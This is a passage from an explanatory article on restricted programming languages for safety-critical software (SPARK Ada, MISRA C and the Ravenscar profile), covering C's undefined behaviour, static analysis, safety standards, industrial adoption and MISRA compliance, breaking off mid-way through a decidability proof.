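# SPARK Ada and MISRA C: restricted languages for safety-critical software and for AI-written code

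## What a safety-critical language subset is

A language subset is a programming language with some features forbidden or restricted so that programs are easier to check. Engineers use subsets mostly for safety-critical software, where a fault can injure or kill people, as in flight controls, railway signalling, car brakes and medical devices. A program in the subset is still a valid program in the full language, and an ordinary compiler will usually accept it. The programmer has fewer ways to write the program, but a tool or a colleague can establish more about its behaviour before anyone runs it.

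SPARK, MISRA C and the Ravenscar profile are three long-established subsets. SPARK and Ravenscar restrict Ada, a language that the US Department of Defense commissioned for embedded systems, which are computers built into other machines. MISRA C restricts C, the language most used for embedded systems today.

### Why full C and full Ada are hard to check

The C standard sets no result for many operations, so the compiler may do anything with them. This is called undefined behaviour. Examples include adding one to the largest value a signed integer can hold, dividing by zero, indexing past the end of an array, and reading a variable before the program has given it a value. A program that does one of these things may crash, print a wrong number, or appear to work for years. If a run contains undefined behaviour, the standard guarantees nothing about any part of that run.

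The C standard leaves these gaps deliberately. Popescu and Lopes (2025), in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, trace many of them to the early aim that each C operation should become a single machine instruction on any processor of the day. Processors differed in details such as how they represented negative numbers, so the standard left those cases open. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, give the example of shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places. Intel processors from the 286 onwards return 1 instead of the expected 0, because they use only the lowest five bits of the shift count and so shift by zero places. If the standard had required either answer, some processors would have needed extra instructions. Other gaps cover plain programming errors that would take a lot of extra computation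 to detect while the program runs.

The current standard, C23, lists 221 undefined behaviours. By August 2026, the C standards committee had adopted changes for the next edition that remove 45 of these, according to *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026). Some of the 45 were oddities, such as a source file that does not end with a newline. Using memory after its lifetime has ended and moving a pointer outside its array are still undefined. Uecker plans to address these with a memory-safety mode that programmers would have to switch on.

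Compilers make matters worse by optimising on the assumption that undefined behaviour never happens. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of `assert(a + 100 > a)`, a check meant to catch overflow. The comparison can only be false if the addition overflows. Since overflow is undefined, the compiler may treat the comparison as always true, and the GCC 4.2.3 compiler deleted the check at a common optimisation setting. (Comparing `a` with the largest integer minus 100, before adding anything, avoids the problem.) Similarly, a function in the Linux kernel read memory through a pointer before testing whether the pointer was null (pointed nowhere). The compiler removed the test as redundant, which opened a security hole.

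Exploiting undefined behaviour makes programs only slightly faster. Popescu and Lopes modified the LLVM compiler so that they could switch off 18 ways of exploiting it, then ran 129 performance tests on 24 programs. They found minimal gains over whole programs, although a single loop can run up to 40% faster on some processors.

Ordinary C and C++ code contains a good deal of undefined behaviour. In *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026) recompiled a Linux desktop with checks that log undefined behaviour as it occurs, then carried out 59 everyday tasks such as opening a calculator or watching a video. They collected nearly 11,000 unique warnings from 32 programs and libraries. Most came from one graphics library, and the clear majority concerned a C++ mechanism that C does not have. Some undefined behaviour is harmless in practice, so not every warning indicates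 a dangerous fault, and desktop software is not built to the standards of a brake controller. The results still give a fair picture of the code programmers write when nothing in their process prevents undefined behaviour.

Pointers cause a second difficulty, in Ada as well as C. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and two pointers can hold the same address. Writing through one then changes what the program reads through the other. This is called aliasing, and because of it, anyone checking a line that writes through a pointer has to consider what else that line might have changed.

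Aliasing can arise even without explicit pointers. In *A Practical Introduction to Formal Development and Verification of High-Assurance Software*, Brosgol and Rogers (2019) give an Ada procedure that receives the global variable `ZG` as its output parameter, `ZF`, and also reads `ZG` directly. `ZG` starts as (0.0, 0.0). The procedure assigns (1.0, -1.0) to `ZF` and then displays `ZG`. If the compiler passes the variable by reference, both names refer to the same memory and the program displays (1.0, -1.0). If the compiler passes a copy, the assignment has not yet reached the original and the program displays (0.0, 0.0). Ada allows the compiler to choose, so a reviewer cannot tell from the source code which pair the program will display.

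Full Ada also has tasks, which run concurrently within one program. Their order depends on timing, which varies from run to run. In a deadlock, tasks block each other forever because each holds something another needs. In priority inversion, an urgent task waits for a resource held by a low-priority task, while medium-priority tasks keep running ahead of the low-priority one and prolong the wait without limit. Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega (2017), in *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile*, judge that analysing a program with unrestricted use of Ada's tasking is not currently feasible. The traditional solution was to avoid tasks and have one loop call a series of procedures in a fixed order. This is easy to analyse, but hard to design for larger systems and awkward to change.

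### Static analysis

A static analyser is a tool that examines source code without running it. A test shows what a program does with the inputs that somebody chose, whereas a property established by static analysis holds for all inputs. How far one can trust the analyser depends on the mistakes it makes, and a few lines of C are enough to show them:

```c
void report(bool sensor_ok, bool display_on)
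{
    int speed;
    if (sensor_ok) {
        speed = read_sensor();
    }
    if (sensor_ok) {
        show(speed);
    }
}
```

The variable `speed` has no value until the program assigns one, and reading it earlier is undefined behaviour. This function avoids that error because it reads `speed` only when `sensor_ok` is true, in which case it has already assigned a value. But an analyser that follows paths through the code without tracking the values of variables cannot determine that the two tests always have the same result. It finds a path that skips the first block and enters the second, so it issues a false positive, a warning about correct code.

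Suppose the second test were `if (display_on)` instead. The program could then take the dangerous path, and the driver might see whatever number was in memory. If the analyser failed to report this real violation, that would be a false negative.

An analysis is sound if it never misses a fault of the kind it checks for, meaning it has no false negatives. Sound analyses usually produce false positives, because for many properties no algorithm can answer correctly for every program, and a sound tool must report a possible fault whenever it can't decide. Bug-finding tools tend to report nothing in such cases, since programmers soon tire of false alarms. Bagnara and colleagues argued in 2018 that this is the wrong approach for checking a safety-critical subset, because whoever is responsible for the code must then look for the missed violations by some other method.

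A subset can ease the trade-off by changing the code instead of the analyser. Java compilers, for example, require a program to set a local variable on every path that leads to a read, whatever the values of the conditions. Under such a rule the function above is illegal, and once the programmer moves the call to `show` into the first block, the crude analyser's result is correct. Bagnara and colleagues recommend this approach for the MISRA C rule against reading unset local variables, even where a more sophisticated analyser could have accepted the original code. Reviewers also have to confirm the result, and if that takes them more than 30 seconds or a minute per variable, the code is too hard to follow.

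### The three subsets

SPARK grew out of work at Southampton University in the 1970s on analysing programs in a subset of Pascal. Its designers considered replacing Pascal with Modula-2, C or Ada, and chose Ada. The name dates from 1988 and stands for SPADE Ada Kernel, after the Southampton analysis tools. Praxis Critical Systems, a British firm, turned the language and its tools into a product, and AdaCore, an Ada compiler company, later developed them with Praxis's successor, Altran. SPARK forbids the aliasing in the `ZF` example. It restricts pointers through an ownership policy, under which only one name at a time may change the memory a pointer reaches. It also limits tasking to the Ravenscar profile or a somewhat larger related profile called Jorvik. Earlier versions excluded exception handling and functions that change variables outside themselves, but the current language allows both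 under certain conditions.

MISRA C came from the car industry. MISRA, originally the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, began in 1990 as part of a British government programme. In 1994 it published guidelines for vehicle software that recommended using a restricted subset of a standard language. Ford and Land Rover were then each writing their own rules for C. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, they agreed that a joint publication would serve the industry better, and the first edition came out in 1998. Other industries adopted it, and the 2004 edition addressed them as well. The current edition, MISRA C:2025, has 225 active guidelines, according to Perforce, which sells a tool for checking them. The guidelines ban dangerous undefined behaviour and constructs that programmers easily misuse or misread. They prohibit recursion, for example, where a function calls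 itself.

The Ravenscar profile is named after the Yorkshire village where the International Real-Time Ada Workshop met in April 1997. The participants chose a small set of tasking features that would still permit analysis. The profile has been a formal part of Ada's definition since 2002, and a programmer turns it on with one line, `pragma Profile(Ravenscar)`. The program then has a fixed set of tasks, which exist from the start and are not supposed to end. Tasks may not call one another directly. They exchange data through protected objects, which give one task at a time exclusive access. A locking rule prevents deadlock and limits how long an urgent task can wait. The profile does not cover the sequential parts of a program, so projects combine it with another subset such as SPARK.

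### Proving properties and forbidding constructs

SPARK and MISRA C restrict their languages for different purposes. SPARK leaves out or limits features so that a tool can prove things about the rest. For example, to check that a program never indexes past the end of an array, the analysis tool GNATprove generates a proof obligation for each array access. This is a logical formula stating that the index lies within the array's bounds, and GNATprove passes it to automatic provers. If they succeed, the error cannot occur on any run. If they fail, the programmer gets a message and must correct the code, give the provers more information or justify the message as a false alarm. False alarms occur because provers sometimes cannot prove a true property, particularly with division and floating-point numbers, according to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*. The guarantees exclude one run-time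 error, running out of memory.

MISRA C mostly works by keeping programmers away from constructs that have led to mistakes. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) describes this approach as preventive, as opposed to bug finding. For example, one rule advises against converting an integer to a pointer, because the conversion can produce an invalid pointer. The conversion is fine when a program has to reach a hardware register at a known address, so breaking the rule is not necessarily an error in the software. The programmer has to show that the conversion is necessary and safe, in terms a colleague can quickly accept. MISRA calls the documented and approved violation a deviation.

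MISRA C also has a rule against undefined behaviour in general and a directive to avoid run-time failures, which together require much of what SPARK sets out to prove. In 2018, Bagnara and colleagues counted 40 of the then 173 guidelines as depending on what a program does when it runs, not just on how it is written. But MISRA C does not prescribe proof for these guidelines, and C's arrays do not carry their bounds and its pointers can point almost anywhere. A team can comply with most of MISRA C by avoiding listed constructs. A program that uses only SPARK's permitted features may still divide by zero, so staying within them establishes rather little until somebody has run the proofs.

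Much of the literature on both subsets comes from people with a stake in them. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, and Bagnara and colleagues work at BUGSENG, which makes a MISRA checker. This matters little for descriptions of how the rules work, but more for claims about their benefits.

### Integrity levels

Safety standards assign software an integrity level, which sets how strict its development must be according to the harm a failure could do. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, uses levels A to D, with D the strictest. DO-178C, for aircraft, uses the reverse order, from level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to level E for software whose failure would not affect safety. A brake controller therefore has to meet much stricter requirements than the entertainment screen in the same car.

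Bagnara and colleagues reported in 2021 that the main functional safety standards either mandate or strongly recommend using a restricted subset of the language for critical software written in C. To comply, the developer chooses a subset, shows how the team checks its code against it, and accounts for every departure from it. If a standard only strongly recommends a subset, the developer may use another method but has to persuade an assessor that it is adequate. Following the subset is not enough to make the software acceptable, since the standards also require testing, reviews and many other activities.

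The level also affects how far a team goes with a subset it has already chosen. AdaCore recommends proof of the absence of run-time errors as the default target for critical software, subject to cost, and reserves proof of the full requirements for the parts with the highest integrity constraints. At the strictest levels, a developer needs evidence for the run-time system, the supporting code that starts tasks and switches between them, as well as for the application. Burns and colleagues explain that full Ada tasking needs a run-time system so complex that such evidence is very hard to produce. The Ravenscar profile removes enough features to make a small run-time system possible.

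## Where SPARK and MISRA C are used, and who requires them

A project's programming language usually determines which subset it can use. A team that chooses C for a brake controller can't use SPARK for that code. Often the team has little choice of language. The company may already have years of working C, the chip may come with only a C compiler, or the customer's contract may name a coding standard. The industry's safety standard then determines how much the team has to justify.

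A product need not be written entirely in SPARK. SPARK code can call libraries written in other languages, but the proofs then depend on assumptions about those libraries. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (Chapman, Dross and colleagues, 2024) advises users to review these assumptions carefully. Its four authors write on behalf of SPARK's development team, so this is a vendor's account.

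### What the safety standards say

The standards for aircraft, cars and trains call for a coding standard, but the developer decides what goes into it. None of them requires SPARK or MISRA C by name.

Bagnara and colleagues list DO-178C, the aviation standard, among those that mandate or strongly recommend a language subset, but it does so indirectly. The developer must write a code standard that identifies the language and any subset of it, and show that the source code conforms. Both requirements apply at levels A to C but not at level D. DO-178C does not rank languages or specify how restrictive the subset should be.

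For cars, part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. It grades each method separately for levels A to D, from least to most critical. Automotive IQ's *Using AUTOSAR C++ coding guidelines to streamline ISO 26262 compliance* explains that two plus signs mean highly recommended, one means recommended and a circle means neutral. Using a language subset gets two plus signs at all four levels, so it is highly recommended throughout but not required. For C, the standard's notes cite MISRA C as an example.

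CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, withdrew the rail standard EN 50128, *Railway applications* (2012), on 30 October 2026. Its successor, EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), has five integrity levels: Basic Integrity, then safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. EN 50716 highly recommends a coding standard up to SIL 2 and makes one mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A team that omits a highly recommended technique has to record its reasons for using an alternative.

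According to AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*, the old standard described "Language Subset" as a separate technique. EN 50716 leaves that entry blank but makes much the same demand elsewhere. Developers must analyse all features of their language for errors that later verification would not detect, and their coding standard must include measures against those errors. At SIL 3 and SIL 4 the language also needs "documented and defined operational semantics", which means the effect of every language element is exactly defined. Full C does not meet this requirement because it has 221 undefined behaviours. A SIL 4 project in C therefore needs something very like MISRA C, although none of these requirements mentions it.

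Ada lost a formal advantage over C when EN 50716 replaced EN 50128. AdaCore's *What is EN 50128?* points out that the older standard highly recommended Ada from SIL 1 to SIL 4 but only recommended C and C++. EN 50716 replaces the list of languages with a list of criteria, so C no longer starts with a lower rating. Ada is still easier to justify, because the guidance in EN 50716 names it as an example of strong type checking and says that a language should check array bounds at run time, which Ada does and C does not.

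EN 50716 also highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but does not require it. CENELEC approves two combinations of techniques for checking components at these levels. Both include testing and measurement of test coverage (how much of the code the tests exercise), but one adds formal proof and the other adds static analysis. If a team uses an approved combination, the assessor must accept the choice and may only ask whether the team applied it correctly. A SPARK project therefore still has to test even if its proofs are complete, and a C project can get the same approval by using a good static analyser instead of formal proof.

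EN 50716's table of software architecture techniques marks artificial intelligence and machine learning as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The neighbouring entries are techniques such as error-detecting codes, which suggests that the entry is about AI running on the train, not AI that writes the train's code. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes a draft amendment that would clear up misunderstandings about AI without changing the technical requirements.

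### Who uses SPARK

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) is the best independent record. It surveys more than 30 formally verified systems that had been put into use, and none of its five authors works for a SPARK vendor. The first four rows below use its figures. The NVIDIA row comes from Chapman and colleagues.

| System | Code size | What the developers proved |
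|---|---|---|
| SHOLIS, which advises on helicopter operations from UK warships | 27,000 lines of executable code | Absence of run-time errors; functional correctness of the most critical part |
| C-130J military transport, mission computers and their backups | 350,000 lines | Absence of run-time errors; agreement with the requirements |
| iFACTS, UK air traffic control | 250,000 lines | Absence of run-time errors |
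| Eurofighter Typhoon, flight control laws | 35,000 lines of Ada | Agreement with the control design, using tools other than SPARK's |
| NVIDIA chip firmware | Not given | Selected functional properties |

iFACTS helps controllers at Swanwick in southern England to predict flight paths and detect conflicts up to 18 minutes ahead. It has been in full operation since November 2011. The SPARK tools of the time generated 152,927 proof obligations from its code and proved 98.76% of them automatically, and engineers analysed the rest by hand. A complete run took three hours. Huang and colleagues also list functional correctness and limits on memory use among the properties verified. Chapman and colleagues use iFACTS as their main example of proving the absence of run-time errors, and mention nothing beyond that. Since SPARK's own developers have every reason to mention a stronger result, the narrower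 description is the safer one.

The Typhoon uses SPARK, but the flight control proof in the table does not count as a SPARK result. The aircraft's developers chose SPARK in the early 1990s for all "Risk Class 1" systems, the most critical ones. Provers and computers were still weak, so at first they used only the language subset and information-flow analysis, which shows which inputs can affect which outputs. The flight control proof came later and used a different method. A tool generated Ada code from diagrams of the control laws, and the British defence company QinetiQ proved that the code matched the diagrams.

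NVIDIA is the most prominent recent adopter of SPARK. It began in 2019 with selected firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, and later set up its own training programme. Chapman and colleagues report that several NVIDIA teams now use SPARK, for example for code that checks that a graphics processor's firmware is authentic and for device drivers for automotive safety. They do not give code sizes or say how much of NVIDIA's firmware is still in C.

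Evidence for the other industries is thinner. *Introduction to Spark* (Jackson, 2023), a University of Edinburgh lecture, lists jet engine control, railway signalling and medical devices among SPARK's applications, but gives no code sizes or proved properties. Huang and colleagues describe one rail system in detail, a driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. Instead of using SPARK, its developers wrote and proved a mathematical model in a notation called B, then generated about 158,000 lines of Ada from it. B has for some time been an established alternative to SPARK for rail companies that want proof.

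This evidence is not enough to estimate market share. Huang and colleagues found their systems through the literature and a questionnaire that drew responses on 20 systems, only 10 of them relevant. For proprietary systems, they relied on documents and interviews, often from the developers. Their survey, revised in January 2026, describes three SPARK systems in detail, the newest of which entered service in 2011. Companies may well have built large SPARK systems since then without publishing the figures.

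### Who uses MISRA C

MISRA C has no comparable list of well-known projects, probably because following it is too ordinary to write about. In its rules for claiming compliance, MISRA (2020) says its guidelines are widely used in critical systems and that many projects specify them as the measure of code quality. Bagnara and colleagues call MISRA C the most widespread subset of C. Both sources have a stake in MISRA C, but other organisations' requirements support their claims. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes a common software architecture, requires basic software modules written in C for its Classic Platform to conform to MISRA C, so the rules apply to many suppliers. Outside the car industry, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory included the 2004 edition's rules in the upper levels of its own C standard for spacecraft.

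Even a reliable count of companies using MISRA C would not show how rigorously they apply it. MISRA says that a claim of compliance is meaningful only if the developer establishes which guidelines apply, how effectively the project enforces them and how far it deviates from them. A supplier that checks every guideline and reviews every deviation may describe itself as using MISRA C, as may one that runs a checker once before delivery.

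### Why MISRA C spread further

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative set of companies on how they chose between SPARK and MISRA C. The usual explanations, which are existing code, tools, engineers and customers, are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from individual projects.

Existing code is probably the strongest influence on which language a company chooses. A company with a million lines of C can start on MISRA C by running a checker over them, and it keeps its compiler, libraries and staff. Moving to SPARK means writing Ada, and for most of SPARK's history a direct translation from C was often impossible. SPARK had no pointers until 2019, which Chapman and colleagues acknowledge ruled out some standard ways of organising data. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, CENELEC's rail standard requires a team that reuses existing software, including old C, to analyse how it could fail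 and to protect the system from those failures. But CENELEC prefers components already developed and verified to the standard, which favours whatever language a company used last time.

The range of compilers and tools also favours C. AdaCore explains that EN 50128 places compilers in its most demanding class of tool because a faulty compiler can introduce errors into the finished program. CENELEC lists the availability of a certified compiler among the reasons for choosing a language. Chip makers nearly always supply a C compiler, but far fewer supply one for Ada. Several companies sell MISRA checkers, whereas SPARK users depend largely on AdaCore. The SPARK tools are open source, which reduces the risk of relying on one supplier, but a manufacturer that has to maintain a train for 30 years may still hesitate to use them.

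The supply of engineers who already know SPARK matters less than one might expect. Over 140 engineers worked on iFACTS with a week of formal training, and Huang and colleagues report that programmers from diverse backgrounds picked up the languages and tools easily. SHOLIS staff had 5 days of training on the specification language and 10 on SPARK. Yet Chapman and colleagues say that further adoption of program proof depends essentially on educating the workforce. These accounts are compatible, because a company already committed to SPARK can train people in a few weeks, while a manager still deciding sees many applicants who know C and few who know Ada. The encouraging reports also come only from successful projects.

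Customers' requirements explain much of where SPARK took hold. The UK Ministry of Defence drafted a standard in 1991 that emphasised formal methods for safety-critical software, and suppliers objected that this was unrealistic. SHOLIS was the first project to try to meet the interim version. The C-130J had to satisfy the Royal Air Force's requirements for static analysis and formal verification as well as the civil aviation standard. Few other customers seem to have asked for proof. Huang and colleagues summarise earlier surveys of projects using SPARK and a relative of B, which found that even regulators were sceptical of proof. A car supplier whose customer asks for MISRA C gains nothing in the contract by proving its code. NVIDIA is an exception because, according to Chapman and colleagues, it adopted SPARK to make its products safer and more secure without a large increase in development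 time and cost.

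## Writing C to the MISRA rules

A supplier whose contract requires MISRA C has to account for all 223 of its current guidelines. Of these, 201 are rules, which concern only the source code and the compiler. A tool can therefore check them in principle, although for undecidable rules no tool can give the right answer for every program. The other 22 are directives, which also depend on something outside the code. Under Directive 3.1, for example, every piece of code must have a documented requirement behind it, which nobody can check without reading the requirements.

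Each guideline is also classed as mandatory, required or advisory. Code must always obey a mandatory guideline, such as Rule 9.1 against reading a local variable before the program has set it. A project needs a deviation to violate a required guideline, such as Rule 1.3, the general ban on undefined behaviour. Advisory guidelines are recommendations, and a team that departs from one must record this but needs no formal approval. SciTools, which makes a static analyser, lists 22 mandatory, 154 required and 47 advisory guidelines, though other vendors categorise a few differently.

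A minority of the guidelines target outright errors. In 2021, Bagnara and colleagues sorted the 175 guidelines then in force by the main reason for each. Only 41 dealt with misuse of the language, compiler or library, which can leave a program without a defined meaning. Another 38 guarded against misreading and mistyping. Rule 7.1, for instance, bans octal constants because `010` means 8 in C. A further 28 restricted features that are useful but hard to use correctly, such as recursion.

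### The editions

MISRA has published four new editions since 1998, with several amendments in between. C90, C99, C11 and C18 in the table are versions of the C standard, named by year.

| Edition | C versions | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | C90 | First edition, for vehicle software |
| 2004 | C90 | Wider audience; specific rules on undefined behaviour in place of general ones; one issue per rule; no more checking without tools |
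| 2012 | C90, C99 | Directives; the mandatory category; labels for undecidable rules; better rationales |
| 2023 | C90 to C18 | Rules for multithreading; earlier amendments merged into one document |
| 2025 | C90 to C18 | Four new guidelines, two deleted, one made optional |

No edition yet covers C23, the current C standard. The largest amendment for security came in 2016 and added 14 guidelines.

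Tool vendors disagree about the current total. Perforce gives 225 and Parasoft gives 224, but 223 is easier to justify. The 2023 edition had 221, and *MISRA C 2025* (LDRA, 2025) reports four additions and two deletions. LDRA employs the chairman of the MISRA C Working Group. SciTools' list also has 223 entries.

Some of the 2025 changes removed conflicts between rules. Previously, every branch of a `switch` statement had to end with `break`. If the branch already ended with `return`, the program could never reach the `break`, and another rule forbids unreachable code. A branch may now end with `return` or `continue` instead, according to *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* by Rozenau (2025), who contributed to the new edition. In 2026 MISRA issued a correction that clarifies some wording. Qt, which also sells a checker, reports that the correction doesn't change which code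 complies, though tools may produce somewhat different warnings.

### A multiplication that overflows

The following two lines look harmless. The types `uint16_t` and `uint32_t` hold unsigned integers (never negative) of 16 and 32 bits.

```c
uint16_t x = 65535U;
uint32_t y = x * x;
```

On a machine with a 32-bit `int`, this multiplication overflows, even though the square of 65,535 is 4,294,836,225 and `y` can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. C does no arithmetic on integers narrower than its standard type `int`. It first converts them to `int` if `int` can hold all their possible values, which is known as integer promotion. Both operands therefore become signed, and their product has to fit in an `int`, whose maximum of 2,147,483,647 is only about half the true product. The result is a signed overflow, which is undefined behaviour, even though the programmer never wrote a signed type.

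The processor often produces the right bits anyway, and `y` gets the expected value. But the compiler may delete a later test for values above 2,147,483,647, as GCC deleted the `assert` check. Ordinary testing can easily miss the fault, since nothing goes wrong until `x` exceeds 46,340. On a machine with a 16-bit `int`, the same line has a defined but useless result. C multiplies in unsigned 16-bit arithmetic, keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the product, and sets `y` to 1.

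MISRA C catches this line with its essential type model, which assigns types to expressions more strictly than C does. According to PVS-Studio, the maker of another analyser, the model gives an expression the type it would have without promotion to `int`, so the product of two 16-bit unsigned numbers counts as a 16-bit unsigned number. The model also separates Boolean, character, signed, unsigned, enumerated and floating-point values, and several rules restrict mixing them. For example, the condition of an `if` must be Boolean, so a programmer has to write `if (speed != 0)` instead of `if (speed)`.

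Rule 10.6 forbids assigning a composite expression to a variable of a wider essential type. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 10.6* defines a composite expression as a non-constant one built with operators such as multiplication, addition or shifts. Here `x * x` is composite, has an essential width of 16 bits and goes into a 32-bit variable, so a checker reports it whatever the value of `x`. The remedy is to widen one operand before multiplying:

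```c
uint32_t y = (uint32_t)x * x;
```

C then converts the other operand to match and multiplies them as 32-bit unsigned integers, which can hold the result. Rule 10.8 forbids writing `(uint32_t)(x * x)` instead, which would not help because the conversion would come after the overflow.

Rule 10.6 compares types rather than checking for overflow, so it can be too strict or too lax. The example violation in IAR's *MISRAC2012-Rule-10.6* adds two 16-bit numbers, 5 and 10, and stores the sum in a 32-bit variable. With a 32-bit `int`, this sum cannot overflow, so the warning matters only if somebody moves the code to a processor with a smaller `int`. But assigning `x * x` to another 16-bit variable satisfies the essential type rules and can still overflow a 32-bit `int`. Only the general guidelines against undefined behaviour and run-time failures cover that case.

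MISRA itself appears to have made a mistake with this expression. Its 2020 compliance document includes an example deviation for vehicle software that multiplies two 16-bit unsigned numbers, again with a 32-bit `int`. The conversions make the compiler call a library routine that takes up to 100 cycles instead of using a single fast instruction. The example therefore omits them, on the grounds that the C standard gives the same result either way. That is true only if the product is no more than 2,147,483,647, and the example sets no limit on the two numbers.

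### Rules that programmers dispute

Rule 15.1 of MISRA C advises against `goto`, which jumps to a labelled line elsewhere in the same function, but does not ban it. Two required rules allow only jumps that go forwards and do not enter a block from outside. The aim is code with a simple structure that is easy to review. Bagnara and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that backward jumps also cause significant problems for designers of static analysers. Programmers mostly defend `goto` for handling errors. If a function starts two devices and the second fails, it has to shut down the first, and a forward jump to clean-up code at the end is often the clearest way to do it. Because Rule 15.1 is advisory, a team can write this without a deviation.

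Under Rule 15.5, a function should have only one exit, at its end. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 15.5* explains that an early `return` can skip later code by accident, and that a reader may not see at once which changes the function has made before leaving. But a function that begins by rejecting bad inputs is usually easier to read if it returns immediately, and requiring a single exit pushes programmers towards deep nesting or the jumps that Rule 15.1 discourages. Rozenau traces the rule to assembly programming, where a jump could go anywhere, whereas every `return` in C goes back to the caller. MISRA has gradually relaxed the rule, which was required in 2004, advisory in 2012 and "disapplied" in 2025, so projects no longer have to check it unless they choose to. Qt warns that ISO 26262 and the general industrial standard IEC 61508 still encourage a single exit, so a car project may have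 to follow the rule anyway.

Under Rule 17.7, a program must use the value that a function returns. C functions often report failure through that value, and a caller that ignores it carries on as if the call had worked. The objection to the rule is that many returned values are useless. The library function `memcpy`, which copies memory, returns the address that the caller has just given it. Programmers can write `(void)` before such a call to show that they are discarding the value deliberately, but Directive 4.7 still requires them to test any error information that a function returns.

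Directive 4.12 forbids dynamic memory allocation, in which a running program requests and releases blocks of memory. A program that releases a block too early may still hold a pointer to it, and one that fails to release blocks eventually runs out of memory. Even a program without these mistakes can fail after days of running because its free memory has broken up into pieces too small to use. Allocation can also take an unpredictable amount of time, which is unacceptable in a brake controller. The directive covers all dynamic allocation, including with allocators that a team writes itself.

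Demand for dynamic allocation is growing nonetheless, and Bagnara and colleagues think the people asking for it do not understand the consequences well enough. They list questions a project would have to answer first, such as whether it knows the most memory it will need and whether the system restarts regularly. One compromise, from Lockheed Martin's C++ standard for a military jet, is to allocate memory only during start-up, so that a shortage shows up in the start-up tests and no allocation can fail in flight.

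Rule 17.2 bans recursion, whether a function calls itself directly or through others. Each call in progress occupies part of a memory area called the stack, and overrunning it can be catastrophic. Without recursion, a tool can add up the memory used along the longest chain of calls and compare the total with the space available. If the program uses recursion, the length of the chain may depend on the input. Bagnara and colleagues concede that recursion makes some tasks much simpler, especially processing nested data such as the text of a programming language, but reply that critical systems seldom need it. When they do, a programmer can usually replace the recursion with a loop and a fixed-size array, and have the program check whether the array is full.

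### Claiming compliance

Since 2020, a claim to follow MISRA C has had to meet the terms of *MISRA Compliance:2020*. The claim can cover only one project, not a whole company. The document assigns duties to a supplier, who writes the code, and an acquirer, who commissions it, though both may be departments of the same firm. They negotiate what is acceptable within the limits that MISRA sets.

The customer and supplier begin by agreeing on a guideline re-categorisation plan, which sets the category of every guideline for the project. They may make a guideline stricter, but they may weaken only advisory guidelines, by disapplying them and recording the reason. MISRA has found that projects have a compelling reason to deviate from few of the required guidelines, so the customer can reasonably make many of them mandatory. A strict plan gives the customer more control but takes more preparation.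 If the supplier decides on exceptions as it goes along, the customer may reject some late in the project, when changing the code is expensive.

The supplier also writes a guideline enforcement plan, which records how it will check each guideline. An entry may name a compiler warning, a message from an analyser, a manual review or some combination. For each tool, the supplier records the version, the settings and evidence that the tool detects violations of the guidelines assigned to it. The supplier can, for example, run the tool on small files that each contain a known violation.

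At the end of the project, the supplier produces a guideline compliance summary, which lists the level of compliance reached for each guideline. A guideline's original MISRA category limits which levels the supplier may enter for it.

| MISRA category | Possible new category | Levels allowed in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | None | Compliant |
| Required | Mandatory | Compliant; deviations |
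| Advisory | Mandatory, required or disapplied | Compliant; deviations; violations; disapplied |

Code from outside the project, such as libraries, device drivers and older programs, may have its own, more lenient plan. The overall summary must then show the weakest result. If the supplier treats an advisory guideline as required in its own code but does not check it in a purchased library, the summary lists that guideline as "disapplied".

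MISRA wants teams to check their code from the start, before reviews and unit tests. A team that waits has to rewrite, review and test again, and may introduce new faults. Late starts are still common. Bagnara and colleagues report that previously unchecked projects tend to have hundreds or thousands of violations of just two rules, which forbid reusing names that C reserves for itself. They advise teams that start late to complete the required documentation first, then fix misuse of the language. Types come next, because changing them takes more work the longer a team waits. For old code with a good record, MISRA accepts that rewriting may be riskier than leaving the violations in place.

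On delivery, the customer receives the enforcement plan, the summary and the records of deviations. The summary has one entry per guideline and no counts, so the customer has to read the records to find out whether "deviations" refers to a single access to a hardware register or to several hundred unconverted multiplications.

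## Checking MISRA rules with static analysers

Since 2012, MISRA has labelled every rule "decidable" or "undecidable". A rule is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the code complies. According to MISRA, every tool that checks an undecidable rule can only answer "possibly" for some programs. A supplier can therefore rely on a good analyser to find every violation of a decidable rule, but needs to know much more about the tool before relying on it for an undecidable one.

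*Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) gives a rule of thumb for telling decidable rules from undecidable ones. Decidable rules depend on information a compiler has, such as the types of variables, the scope of names and the form of statements. Undecidable rules nearly always depend on what happens when the program runs, such as the value in a variable or whether the program ever reaches a certain line. Rule 15.1, the advice against `goto`, is decidable because a parser (the part of a compiler that breaks source text into statements) finds every `goto` in the text, whether or not the program ever executes it.

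### Why no tool can fully check for unset variables

Rule 9.1, which forbids reading unset local variables, is undecidable. The proof uses a result from the 1930s that no function `halts(P, I)` can always determine correctly whether program P eventually stops when given input I. To show this, Bagnara and colleagues construct a program that calls `halts` on its own source code. The program loops forever if the result is "yes" and stops if it is "no", so `halts` is wrong in both cases.

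The same limit applies to Rule 9.1. Take any program P, change it so that it sets all its own variables when it declares them, and put it in a function called `run_P`:

```c
int main(void)
{
    int x;
    run_P();
    return x;
}
```

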